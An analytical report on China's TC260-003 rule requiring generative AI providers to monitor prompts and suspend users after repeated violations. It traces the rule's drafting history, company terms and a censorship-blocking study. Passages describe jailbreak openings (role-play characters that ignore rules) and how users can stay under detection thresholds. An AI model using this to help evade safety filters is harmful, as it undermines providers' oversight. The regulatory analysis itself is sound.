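# User input monitoring and account sanctions under China's TC260-003 requirements for generative AI

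## What must a provider do when a user enters forbidden content?

A Chinese state standards committee released TC260-003, a technical document on the safety of generative AI services, on 29 February 2024. It requires companies that offer these services to the public to check what users type. If a user enters forbidden content three times in a row or five times in one day, or obviously tries to make the model produce it, the company must suspend the user's service or take a similar measure.

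The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek and Zhipu AI among its drafters, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so several of the companies that must follow the rule helped write it. A separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), handles supervision and is the main regulator of online content and public generative AI services.

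China's binding regulation in this field is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to "providers", meaning organisations or people who offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an API, the interface other software uses to call a model. They do not cover companies that use a model only in-house.

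Article 17 requires a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to assess the service's safety and file with the regulator. 崔, 范 and colleagues warn in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide for companies, that any service that gives the public information or interaction may qualify. The provider submits an application form, a safety assessment report, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions to the CAC's provincial office. The provincial office reviews the documents, tests the service and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews and tests it again. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provider also supplies test accounts with and without its extra moderation, so that reviewers can see how much of the safety comes from the filters.

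MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025. Another 435 applications, which only call a model that someone else has filed, had completed a lighter procedure called registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April 2026.

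### Legal force

TC260 instructs providers to assess their compliance with TC260-003 when they file, and to submit the report. This requirement gives the document its force, since it is not a law and contains no penalties. For each provision, the provider enters "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. If the provider does the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal part must sign the report.

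Clause 9.1 allows a provider to depart from a provision if it describes its own measure in detail and proves that the measure has the same safety effect. A company could in principle replace the count of three with, for example, a risk score that builds up over several weeks. It would still have to enter "does not conform" for that provision, and the report's overall conclusion would then be that the service meets the requirements only partially. TC260 does not explain how much the difference matters to a CAC reviewer.

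The duty to check inputs and act against users is a "shall" (应) provision in the Chinese original, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). Such provisions count towards the overall conclusion, unlike those with 宜 ("should").

A provider that neglects this duty therefore first risks trouble when it files. Any later penalty would have to be based on the Interim Measures or the statutes behind them. Where those statutes have no applicable provision, Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows the authorities to warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and in serious cases to order it to suspend the service. The 2025 enforcement cases that 崔 and colleagues collected all concern missing assessments or filings, and none concerns a failure to suspend a user. In Shanghai, for example, the local CAC office opened cases against three websites that had switched generative functions back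 on without passing an assessment.

The recommended national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), builds on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the duty to act against users who enter forbidden content but lets providers set the numerical thresholds.

### From Article 14 to clause 7(g)(1)

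Article 14 of the Interim Measures is the legal basis for sanctions against users. Under its first paragraph, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. Under the second, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities through the service must respond with measures such as a warning, a limit on functions, or suspension or termination of service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities.

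The duty in Article 14 begins only when the provider "discovers" something, and the article sets no numerical threshold. Clause 7(g)(1) of TC260-003 adds a duty to look for forbidden content and a point at which the provider must act. The clause works in three steps.

The provider first uses "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users enter. A keyword filter compares the prompt with a list of words. A classification model is a machine-learning system that sorts text into categories, so it can in principle tell a slur from a question about a slur.

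Next, the provider checks the user's record against the violation thresholds. It must act when a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day, or is "obviously inducing" the generation of such information. Obvious inducement covers both jailbreaking, which is wording prompts to get around a model's refusals, and more direct requests for forbidden material.

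The provider then sanctions the account, taking "measures such as suspending the provision of services" "in accordance with the law and with the contract". Suspension is an example, so a lesser or harsher measure may also satisfy the clause. The phrase about law and contract, 依法依约, comes from Article 14 in the Chinese text of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*. The contract is the service agreement that Article 9 requires providers to sign with registered users. A provider that wants to suspend users should write the grounds into that agreement, which the CAC will see at filing.

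The middle step is ambiguous. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, obvious inducement is a separate trigger, so one attempt is enough. In the Chinese sentence, the words for "three consecutive times or five times in one day" come before both verbs, "enter" and "obviously induce", so a reader could apply the counts to both. A user could then make two jailbreak attempts in a row without triggering this step. The translators' reading seems more natural for a safety rule, but a provider that wanted to be lenient could argue for the other.

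Clause 7(g)(1) also covers more than Article 14, which concerns illegal activities. The clause extends to "unhealthy" information, which Chinese regulation discourages but does not always make illegal. But the clause does not require the provider to report the user. Whether the provider must report a suspended user to the authorities depends on whether the conduct amounts to illegal activity under Article 14. Entering five crude jokes in an afternoon, for example, probably does not.

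### What counts as forbidden content

"Illegal and unhealthy information" is a term from an earlier CAC regulation on online content, which lists 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types. For the purposes of TC260-003, TC260 points mainly to 29 risks in four parts of an appendix:

- Appendix A.1 has eight risks under the heading of socialist core values. They include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the image of the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and "false and harmful information".
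- Appendix A.2 has nine kinds of discrimination, among them by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age and health.
- Appendix A.3 has five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Appendix A.4 has seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to physical or mental health.

Appendix A.5 adds two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, for a total of 31, but the sanctions rule does not cover these two.

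TC260 wrote this appendix for training data and model output, and it fits user input less well. A chatbot that prints a stranger's telephone number has violated that person's privacy. Read literally, the appendix may also cover a user who pastes in an email with a telephone number in the signature and asks for a summary. It would not be sensible to suspend an account for that, but the document gives no test for distinguishing the two cases.

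The requirements for detection tools are uneven in the same way. Under TC260-003, the keyword library should hold at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week. It has to cover only the 17 risks in Appendices A.1 and A.2, with a suggested minimum of 200 keywords for each risk in A.1 and 100 for each in A.2. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so a provider has wide discretion over the other 7,500. The library needs no keywords for commercial violations or violations of personal rights. The sizes and the weekly update are "should" provisions in the Chinese text, but local practice is stricter. In Guangdong, according to 崔 and colleagues, a filing needs at least 10,000 keywords and at least 200 for each of the 17 risks, and some other provinces ask for more than 10,000.

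### Other duties that attach to the same prompt

If a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet that stirs up hatred against an ethnic group, clause 7(g)(2) of TC260-003 requires the provider to make sure that the model refuses, even if this is the user's first such prompt. Under clause 7(g)(1), the provider must also count the prompt toward sanctions on the user, whether or not the model refused it. A provider whose model refuses every such prompt could therefore still breach the sanctions duty by letting the same user keep asking all day.

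Clause 7(g)(2) also protects users by requiring providers to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or obviously aimed at forbidden content. To test this, providers build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample from the bank. A keyword filter is likely to make mistakes on these subjects. For example, a student's question about a separatist movement may contain a listed word and count as a violation under a crude reading of clause 7(g)(1), even though it deserves a normal answer under clause 7(g)(2).

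Clause 6(b)(2) requires a safety check of user input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. The check results in a milder or differently framed answer and has no consequence for the account. Clause 7(i)(2) requires providers to monitor input for malicious attacks in order to keep the service running. Its examples are floods of traffic that overwhelm a server, malicious web scripts, and injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands inside ordinary input. A jailbreak might fall under this clause if it counts as an injection attack, but the other examples suggest that the drafters had conventional hacking in mind.

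### What TC260 left open

TC260 set no length for a suspension, so an hour or a year would satisfy the clause. The provider does not have to warn the user after the second violation or tell the user afterwards which prompts led to the suspension. Users have no specific right of appeal, but Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to run a complaints channel with published time limits, and a suspended user can presumably complain there.

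The units of counting are also vague. "One day" may mean a calendar day or any 24 hours. "Consecutive" may refer to prompts within one conversation or across several, and it is unclear whether a harmless prompt such as "thank you" breaks the run. If businesses use a service through an API, the "user" may be a company with thousands of customers behind a single account, since the Interim Measures define users as organisations as well as individuals. One forbidden prompt from each of five customers could then put the whole company over the limit. TC260-003 does not require providers to combine the counts when one person has several accounts.

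The most consequential gap is that TC260 set no accuracy target for input detection, either for the share of violations that the filter must catch or for the share of innocent prompts that it may flag. By contrast, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at least 90% of sampled output must be free of the listed risks. Providers must employ monitoring staff, but the duties in the accompanying note are to follow national policy and analyse complaints, and do not include checking a flag before a suspension takes effect.

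### The thresholds in numbers

How strict the thresholds are depends almost entirely on that missing accuracy figure. If a user sends only violating prompts, all within one day, and the filter detects each one independently with probability d, the fifth detection comes after an average of 5/d prompts. Three detections in a row take an average of 1/d + 1/d² + 1/d³ prompts, which equals (1 − d³)/((1 − d)d³), because every miss resets the count to zero.

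| Share of violations detected (d) | Prompts until the fifth detection | Prompts until three detections in a row | Prompts until whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,110 | 49.7 |

With a good filter, the limit of three detected violations in a row triggers nearly all suspensions, and it stops the user after about four attempts. With a poor filter, users almost never reach that limit, and only the daily total matters. A patient user can also avoid both limits by stopping at four detected violations a day and putting harmless prompts in between, which allows 1,460 detected violations a year. Only the rule on obvious inducement could catch such a person.

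If a filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts, a lawful user who sends 50 prompts a day has about a 0.015% chance of getting five or more false flags in a day. Among a million such users, that is about 150 people a day. If the filter wrongly flags 5%, the daily chance rises to about 10%, and the user has a 96% chance of reaching the threshold of five in a day at least once within a month.

All these rates are illustrative, and the assumption that errors are independent is wrong. Real errors cluster by user and by subject. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a novelist working on a violent scene, will trigger the same filter repeatedly, while most people never trigger it. Suppose the average false-flag rate is still 1%, but all the false flags fall on a tenth of users, whose innocent prompts are flagged 10% of the time. More than half of that group would then reach five flags on any given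 day. That is 5.7% of all users, nearly 400 times the figure under independence. A single error rate for a filter is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent people the provider will suspend.

Clustering affects jailbreakers as well. The filter will probably recognise most small variations of a well-known jailbreak. If the provider only refused these prompts, the attacker could keep rewording them until one worked. A suspension after three or four attempts stops him, or at least forces him to find another account. The benefit shrinks as the attacker gets better, because a disguise that fools the model may well fool the filter too, and a low d allows dozens of further attempts. At d = 0 the averages in the table become infinite, because a prompt that the filter passes as harmless doesn't count towards a suspension, whatever the model produces in reply.

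## How did the suspension rule enter the text, and why did its numbers disappear?

TC260 added the suspension rule to TC260-003 between October 2023 and February 2024, after the public consultation had closed. Eleven weeks after the final text came out, a draft national standard replaced the numbers three and five with vaguer words. No known drafting notes or company comments explain either change. The CAC had already proposed the underlying duty to check user input and sanction offenders in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT.

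### Earlier rules

The closest predecessor to the suspension rule covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 10 requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces. Providers must also act against users who break the rules by warning them, limiting functions, or suspending or closing their accounts. Both duties were already in Article 10 of the January 2022 draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

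Like Article 10, clause 7(g)(1) of TC260-003 has the provider check the input and then sanction the user, but it adds counting. This similarity is the only basis for inferring that the clause derives from Article 10, since TC260 names the Interim Measures as the regulation that TC260-003 supports.

The Interim Measures contain only half of the rule, the duty to act against users who break the law. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai Peng, 2023), also from Zhong Lun, compares the draft with the final text. Article 19 of the draft would have required providers to suspend or terminate service when they discovered a user breaking the law or violating business ethics or social morality. Its examples were online hype, malicious posts and comments, spam, malware and improper marketing. The CAC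 merged this article into Article 14 of the final text and narrowed the grounds to illegal activities. It also added warnings and limits on functions as milder options, and required providers to keep records and report. Neither version requires providers to check input or count violations.

The CAC dropped two other provisions of the April draft that would have affected suspensions. Article 9 would have required providers to collect users' real identities under the Cybersecurity Law, making it harder for a suspended user to return with a new account. The Cybersecurity Law itself still applies. Article 11 would have banned providers from profiling users based on their input and usage, unless other laws allowed it. A running count of a user's violations is arguably a small profile, so clause 7(g)(1) might have been hard to reconcile with the ban. The final Article 11 instead forbids providers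 from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping input and usage records that can identify users.

### The drafters

TC260 lists 35 organisations as drafters of TC260-003. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, comes first, followed by the national response team for network emergencies. Besides the companies and the police research institute already mentioned, the list includes eight universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and AI developers such as Baichuan AI and SenseTime.

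The list for GB/T 45654-2025 has 41 organisations. About two dozen were also on the earlier list, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek and the police institute. The later list omits Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime and adds DeepSeek, Kuaishou and 01.AI. Yao Xiangzhen heads the individual drafters of both documents.

Largely the same group wrote the rule with numbers and the rule without them. The lists of drafters do not show who proposed which clause, and the two drafts for public comment name no drafters. The lists therefore can't establish whether, for example, the police wanted strict counts and the companies later removed them.

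### Four versions of the rule

| | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check to guide the model towards "positive" content | 6(b)(2) | 6(b)(2) | None | None |
| Input check linked to sanctions | None | 7(g)(1) | 7(e)(1) | 6.5(a) |
| Limit on violations in a row | None | Three | "Many times" | "Many times" |
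| Limit on violations in one day | None | Five | "A certain number of times" | "A certain number of times" |
| Response to obvious inducement | Refuse, 7(f)(1) | Refuse, 7(g)(2), and sanction, 7(g)(1) | Refuse, 6(b)(3) | Refuse, 5.2(d) |
| Duty to announce the sanctions rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method for assessing the sanctions rule | None | None | None | B.2.3.5 |

The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), already contained the input check that steers the model's answer and the duty to refuse obviously extreme or inducing questions. Neither affected the user's account.

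The consultation on this draft ran from 11 to 25 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft had no suspension rule, so the public had no opportunity to comment on the three-and-five rule before it became final. Comments from the consultation may have prompted TC260 to add the rule, but there is no evidence either way.

The addition attracted little attention. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, went through the changes in the final text without mentioning suspensions. It focused more on a ban on using third-party foundation models that had not been filed. Georgetown's translators singled out a new assessment of the hardware and software supply chain.

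TC260 also seems to have added the rule to a document it had designed for other purposes. All four versions describe classification models as tools that providers generally use to filter training data and assess generated content. The descriptions don't mention user input, although the last three versions elsewhere name classification models as a way to check it. This may be why TC260 never set an accuracy target for input detection.

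#### From a duty to suspend to a duty to announce

The May 2024 draft, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued for comment, changed the provider's duty as well as the numbers. Under TC260-003, the provider must suspend the user or take a similar measure. Under the draft, the provider must check input and must "set and announce" a rule under which it will suspend users or take similar measures. The final standard has the same wording in clause 6.5(a). In the Chinese text from TC260, the word for "shall" (应) likewise applies to the checking, setting and announcing, while the suspension is part of the rule to be announced.

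Read literally, a provider could satisfy clause 6.5(a) with a published rule that it never applies. I would be surprised if TC260 intended this.

A provider that ignored its own announcement would break a promise to its users, and Article 14 of the Interim Measures would still require it to act against illegal activities.

The change helps users somewhat, because TC260-003 did not require providers to announce the limits. But Clause 6.5(a) does not clearly require providers to disclose the actual number, so a notice that merely repeats "many times" and "a certain number of times" might be enough. Honest users would learn very little from such a notice. An exact number would be fairer, but determined users could use it to stay under the limit each day.

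#### Obvious inducement

The May 2024 draft removed obvious inducement as a ground for suspension and kept it only as a ground for refusal, as does the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Under the stricter reading of TC260-003, one blatant jailbreak attempt was enough for a sanction. The national standard requires the model to refuse the request, but the provider need not act against the user unless the prompt also counts as entering illegal or unhealthy information.

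That condition matters because a jailbreak prompt may contain nothing forbidden. Someone might ask the model to play a character who ignores all rules, and name the forbidden subject only after the model agrees. The opening prompt is an inducement, but it is hard to call illegal information. Under the national standard, a user could try dozens of such openings without reaching any limit the provider must set. The change also removes the only part of the old rule that could catch a user who stops at four detected violations every day.

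Clause 5.3(a) of GB/T 45654-2025 may fill part of the gap. It lists injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) as examples of malicious input. Jailbreaks fit this list much better than the one in TC260-003, which is mostly conventional hacking. But the clause only requires the provider to guard against attacks and has no sanction for the attacker.

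### How an assessor checks the rule

TC260-003 gave assessors methods for testing training data, model output and refusals, but none for the sanctions rule. The May 2024 draft had no method for it either. A method first appears in the final national standard, as B.2.3.5, which covers clause 6.5 as a whole.

The assessor checks the provider's technical documents for a description of a mechanism that detects forbidden input. The assessor then checks that the provider has set and published a rule on violations, including suspension or similar measures. Finally, the assessor checks whether the number of monitoring staff suits the size of the service, checks the records for improvements based on their work, and interviews them about their duties. The service must pass every check to conform.

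A provider with a suitable technical document, a published rule and well-prepared staff could pass without ever having suspended a user. The interviews are unlikely to show whether it suspends anyone, because the listed duties of the monitoring staff still do not include suspensions.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China included more practical tests elsewhere in the same appendix. Under B.2.3.3, if a service lets users opt out of having their input used for training, the assessor checks that the opt-out works. Under B.2.3.4, the assessor compares records of past complaints with the provider's own rules and deadlines. To test refusals, the assessor asks the model at least 300 questions from each of two test banks.

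A similar test of suspensions would take little time. The assessor could log in with a test account, enter forbidden prompts until reaching the published limit, and see whether the service stops. Checking a sample of past suspensions for mistakes would take longer, but it would provide the accuracy figure missing from all four versions. Appendix B is for reference only, so an assessor may go further than B.2.3.5. The CAC may also run its own tests when a provider files.

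### Possible reasons for dropping the numbers

Public comments on the national standard cannot explain the missing numbers, which were already gone when the consultation opened. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) relays TC260's account of the drafting, which does not mention the suspension rule. According to that account, work began in June 2023, before the Interim Measures were final. On 11 May 2024, the drafters presented their text to a TC260 working group on new technology, which agreed to release it for comment. They made their last changes in response to feedback received by 14 May, and the public then had until 22 July to comment.

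Geopolitechs interprets the vaguer wording as a relaxation that gives providers "more flexibility", but this effect is not evidence of the drafters' motive. The same draft also dropped the ban on unfiled third-party foundation models, which Geopolitechs suggests was due to objections from Chinese industry and experts. Companies may have objected to the suspension rule as well. TC260 described TC260-003 as widely practised and as having achieved "a good consensus" among regulators and companies, but this is weak evidence against such objections, because a committee promoting its own standard would be unlikely to dwell on complaints.

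The drafters apparently wanted providers to choose the suspension thresholds themselves, since they kept other numbers. The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 still requires 90% of sampled output to be free of the listed risks, and still excludes training sources with more than 5% illegal and unhealthy information. The minimum of 10,000 keywords moved to the reference appendix. TC260 could have moved the suspension thresholds of three and five there too, as suggested values, but B.2.3.5 repeats the vague wording.

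That choice makes technical sense, whether or not the drafters had this reason in mind, because the right limit depends on how often the filter is wrong. Suppose again that a nurse who asks about overdoses sends 50 innocent prompts a day, each with a 10% chance of a false flag. If the provider raises the daily limit from five flags to ten, her chance of reaching it on a given day falls from 57% to 2.5%. She would still reach a separate limit of three flags in a row on about 4% of days.

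The higher daily limit barely weakens security against a crude attacker, because with a good filter the limit of three in a row stops him first. A patient attacker who mixes in harmless prompts benefits more, since he can now make nine detected attempts a day instead of four. A provider with an accurate filter has less reason to accept that tradeoff. Flexible limits could also help business customers, because a provider could set a higher limit for an account used by thousands of people than for a personal one.

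GB/T 45654-2025 weakens this argument because it does not require providers to measure their filters' errors or justify the limit they choose. A provider could set the daily limit at 100 because suspensions are bad for business, and clause 6.5(a) does not clearly rule that out.

### Two overlapping documents

GB/T 45654-2025 does not mention TC260-003, even in its list of references, and does not state that it replaces the earlier document. Its introduction states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, which overlaps with the purpose of TC260-003. A provider that wants to satisfy both would be safest keeping the limits of three and five, treating obvious inducement as a further ground for sanctions, and publishing the whole rule.

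## How have Chinese AI services applied the rule?

Chinese providers filter prompts and reserve the right to suspend users, but the terms of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu do not specify how many violations lead to suspension. The best outside test is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, who sent politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. At least two blocked more prompts in a day than TC260-003 allows before a sanction, but the paper mentions no suspended accounts. The CAC publishes totals for its campaigns against AI misuse, but no separate figure for users suspended from chatbots over their prompts.

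### What the companies promise

The Chinese usage policy for Alibaba's chatbot Qwen, *使用政策* (2025), took effect on 13 December 2025. It mentions safety filtering of prompts as one of several layers of protection. Users may not attempt jailbreaks or disguise forbidden words to get past detection. Alibaba may suspend an account or refuse it access over violations that it finds itself or learns of from reports. Users who think Alibaba has made a mistake can appeal.

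Alibaba's policy took effect six weeks after GB/T 45654-2025, which requires providers to announce a rule on repeated violations. The policy sets no threshold for suspension, not even the standard's vague "many times". Taken alone, it would let Alibaba suspend a user after any number of violations.

Alibaba's older user agreement, *通义用户服务协议* (2025), comes closer to the standard. It dates from March 2025, when the product was still called Tongyi, and allows Alibaba to close the account of a user who repeatedly and seriously breaks its product rules. Alibaba may also report illegal conduct to the authorities and hand over the user's records. It may infer a breach from a user's personal information and behaviour, and a user who cannot adequately explain an anomaly in that data counts as being in breach. This is harsh on users whose prompts are unusual but innocent. Alibaba may have replaced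 this agreement since it renamed the product.

DeepSeek's English-language *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to review users' behaviour with risk filters and databases of illegal content features. Possible sanctions range from a warning to closing the account and prohibiting re-registration. DeepSeek also commits to keeping records of suspected illegal conduct and reporting it to the authorities. The clause closely follows Article 14 of the Interim Measures but does not include the counting rule in TC260-003.

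Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, may block content, freeze or close an account, or revoke benefits that the user has paid for, according to its help page *Account suspension & appeals*. Suspended users can appeal by email, and Moonshot promises to reply as soon as possible.

Zhipu's *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024) covers its API platform and dates from June 2024, about three months after TC260-003. It bars customers from inducing the model to produce forbidden content, a ban that resembles the "obvious inducement" wording in clause 7(g)(1). Zhipu may inspect how customers use the service and may cut off their access, notifying the customer and the authorities. The customer can object and submit evidence.

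A business may have thousands of people using its service through one API account. The Zhipu agreement requires customers that offer a public service to set up their own content review and user management, which leaves the monitoring of individual users to them. The agreement does not specify whether violations by those users would count against the business account.

| Terms | Input detection | Way to challenge a sanction | Reporting to the authorities |
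|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese policy and agreement | Prompt filtering | Appeal | Yes |
| DeepSeek, English terms | Risk filters on user behaviour | General complaints channel | Yes |
| Kimi, help page | Not mentioned | Appeal by email | Not mentioned |
| Zhipu, Chinese API agreement | Right to inspect use | Objection with evidence | Yes |

None of these documents specifies how long a suspension lasts either, so an honest user cannot tell how close they are to being suspended or for how long.

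The table omits ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie Bot because no user agreement was available to compare for either. Hu (2024), in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age*, reports that ByteDance extended Doubao's privacy policy in March 2024 to cover what users type, including dialogue and search text. ByteDance would need such data to keep a record of violations, but collecting it does not show that the company keeps one.

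#### Differences between Chinese and international terms

An undated English *Usage Policy* from Alibaba covers its AI products in general, without naming Qwen. Alibaba may stop serving users after "repeated or serious violations", and may first contact them for a detailed review and ask them to correct their conduct. It enforces the policy with automated systems, human review and user reports. The Chinese usage policy offers an appeal, which the English one lacks, but does not mention human review.

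The lists of forbidden content differ more. The Chinese Tongyi agreement bans harm to the honour of the state, distortion of the deeds of heroes and martyrs, and other categories from Chinese content law. Alibaba's English policy and DeepSeek's English terms focus on matters such as child abuse, violence, fraud and harassment, and do not name these political categories. Foreign users can still encounter political filtering. When Ablove and colleagues used Qwen from the United States, it blocked two of their three English questions about disputed sovereignty.

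The contracting company may differ too. Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 21 January, bind the user to a company registered in Singapore. The *terms of use* for Z.ai, Zhipu's international service, allow it to suspend a user who is in breach "in our sole and absolute opinion".

### From an account to a person

Phone registration makes it harder for suspended users to open another account. Chinese chatbots commonly require users to verify a mobile number with a code sent by text message, according to Ablove and colleagues, and often accept only mainland numbers, which begin with +86 and are linked to the identity cards of citizens and residents. The chatbot company may hold only the number, but the authorities could presumably trace it to its owner.

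Under the Tongyi agreement, Alibaba may suspend or cancel all of a user's accounts after a violation on one. It treats accounts as belonging to the same user if they share identity information, or if it concludes that one person controls them. Users register with a phone number or log in through a real-name account on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping service, or Alipay, its payment affiliate.

This goes further than TC260-003 requires. It is unclear from the agreement whether Alibaba also adds up violations across accounts, so that two on one account and one on another would count as three.

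The link between an account and a person is weaker outside China. DeepSeek's English terms let users register with an email address, which is free to replace, so a ban on re-registration would be hard to enforce. Kimi used to require a text message but later began accepting Google logins, according to Ablove and colleagues' slides on the study.

### Input detection as a cloud service

A small company can use another company's filter instead of building its own. Alibaba Cloud, for example, offers a safety check with a question-answering API that businesses can add to their products. According to its documentation, *知识问答安全审核接入*, the check is off by default, and the business can turn it on with one setting.

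Alibaba Cloud checks the user's question before the model answers. If the question violates its rules, the API returns an error for sensitive information. Otherwise, the model starts to answer, and the service checks that text too. When the answer appears piece by piece, the check runs every ten characters.

This covers the detection step of clause 7(g)(1), but the business has to do the counting. The request has fields for the conversation and the application but none for the individual user, and the error doesn't include a running total. To apply a limit of three or five, the business would have to match each error to a user, store it and suspend the account itself.

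### What the chatbots blocked in March 2025

Ablove and colleagues studied Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, all with web search switched on. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, and put each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent the resulting 240 queries to each chatbot five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 1,200 attempts per chatbot.

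A program typed each query into a new chat, pausing as a human typist would. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the chatbot's server, which let them distinguish the model's refusals from blocks by a separate filter and see when each block occurred. An input block occurs before the chatbot searches or answers. A search block occurs during or just after the search. An output block interrupts or hides an answer the model has already begun to write.

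| Chatbot | Queries blocked at least once (of 240) | Total blocks (of 1,200 attempts) | Input blocks | Search blocks | Output blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 504 | 1 | 107 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 384 | 60 | 121 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 230 | 87, including search blocks | See previous column | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | 223 | 165 | 0 | 58 |
| Doubao | 14 | Not stated | 88.7% of blocks | 0 | 11.3% of blocks |

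Some of these entries are calculated from the paper's other figures, either by subtraction or from its percentages. The paper's text gives 143 as the number of input blocks for DeepSeek, which appears to be a mistake, because 143 is 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks and the paper gives that percentage for output.

Baidu-Chat blocked more than three quarters of the queries at least once, while Doubao blocked about 6%. All five chatbots blocked slightly more queries in Chinese than in English. The study did not count refusals that came from the model itself, so a chatbot that blocked few queries may still have refused to answer others.

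#### Consistent input blocks and erratic output blocks

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same inputs in all five runs. All four blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown. Baidu-Chat almost never blocked queries at the input stage, but it stopped some just after starting a search, which has much the same effect.

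Output blocking was far less consistent. Of the 349 queries that triggered an output block, only 29 did so in all five runs, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and the filter therefore checks different text. For example, DeepSeek often blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name.

Output filters are less consistent than input filters, so a provider that counted output blocks against the user could record a violation for a question on Monday and none for the same question on Tuesday. Clause 7(g)(1) avoids most of this problem by counting what users enter or obviously try to induce. But the earlier calculations treated the chance of detection as independent for each prompt, whereas input filters almost always catch or almost always miss a given wording. A user who sends a blocked question three times will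 therefore reach the limit of three, while one whose wording the filter misses can repeat it indefinitely. Ablove and colleagues eventually got a version of every blocked query past the filters, so a determined user can probably avoid being counted.

A filter can also consistently block questions it should allow. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at the input stage in simplified Chinese, although TC260-003 requires services to answer ordinary questions like this one. If Kimi treated every input block as a violation, a user who asked this question three times in a row would qualify for a suspension.

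#### No reported suspension

The study was designed to measure blocked prompts, not account sanctions, but its figures allow a rough check. The researchers did at most one run per chatbot per day, and Qwen blocked 33 inputs in each run, more than six times the daily limit of five in TC260-003. No national standard had yet replaced that document's numbers. Kimi blocked 60 inputs over five runs, an average of 12 per run and more than twice the limit. The paper describes rate limits, error messages and pop-ups suggesting a change of subject, but no suspension, and the researchers completed all five runs on every chatbot.

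These results are some evidence that Qwen and Kimi did not automatically suspend users after five input blocks, but only weak evidence that they ignored the rule. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, while the researchers worked from the United States, with extra tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. A provider could easily exempt foreign accounts. For Kimi, the researchers opened a new browser session for every query to get around its limit on free questions, which may have prevented Moonshot from linking the queries to one user.

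The companies may also block some prompts without counting them as violations by the user. A question about 1989 is politically sensitive, but the question itself is hard to call illegal information. A provider could block it to be safe and count only prompts such as a request to write separatist propaganda.

The traffic contained signs of this finer sorting. Doubao's server sent a hidden risk code from 0 to 13, and only four of those values accompanied blocks. Qwen attached subject tags, including "Politics" and "Core Socialist Values", to prompts it did not block. A provider could therefore count a prompt toward an account sanction while still answering it, or block one without counting it, and an outside tester could not tell which prompts were counted.

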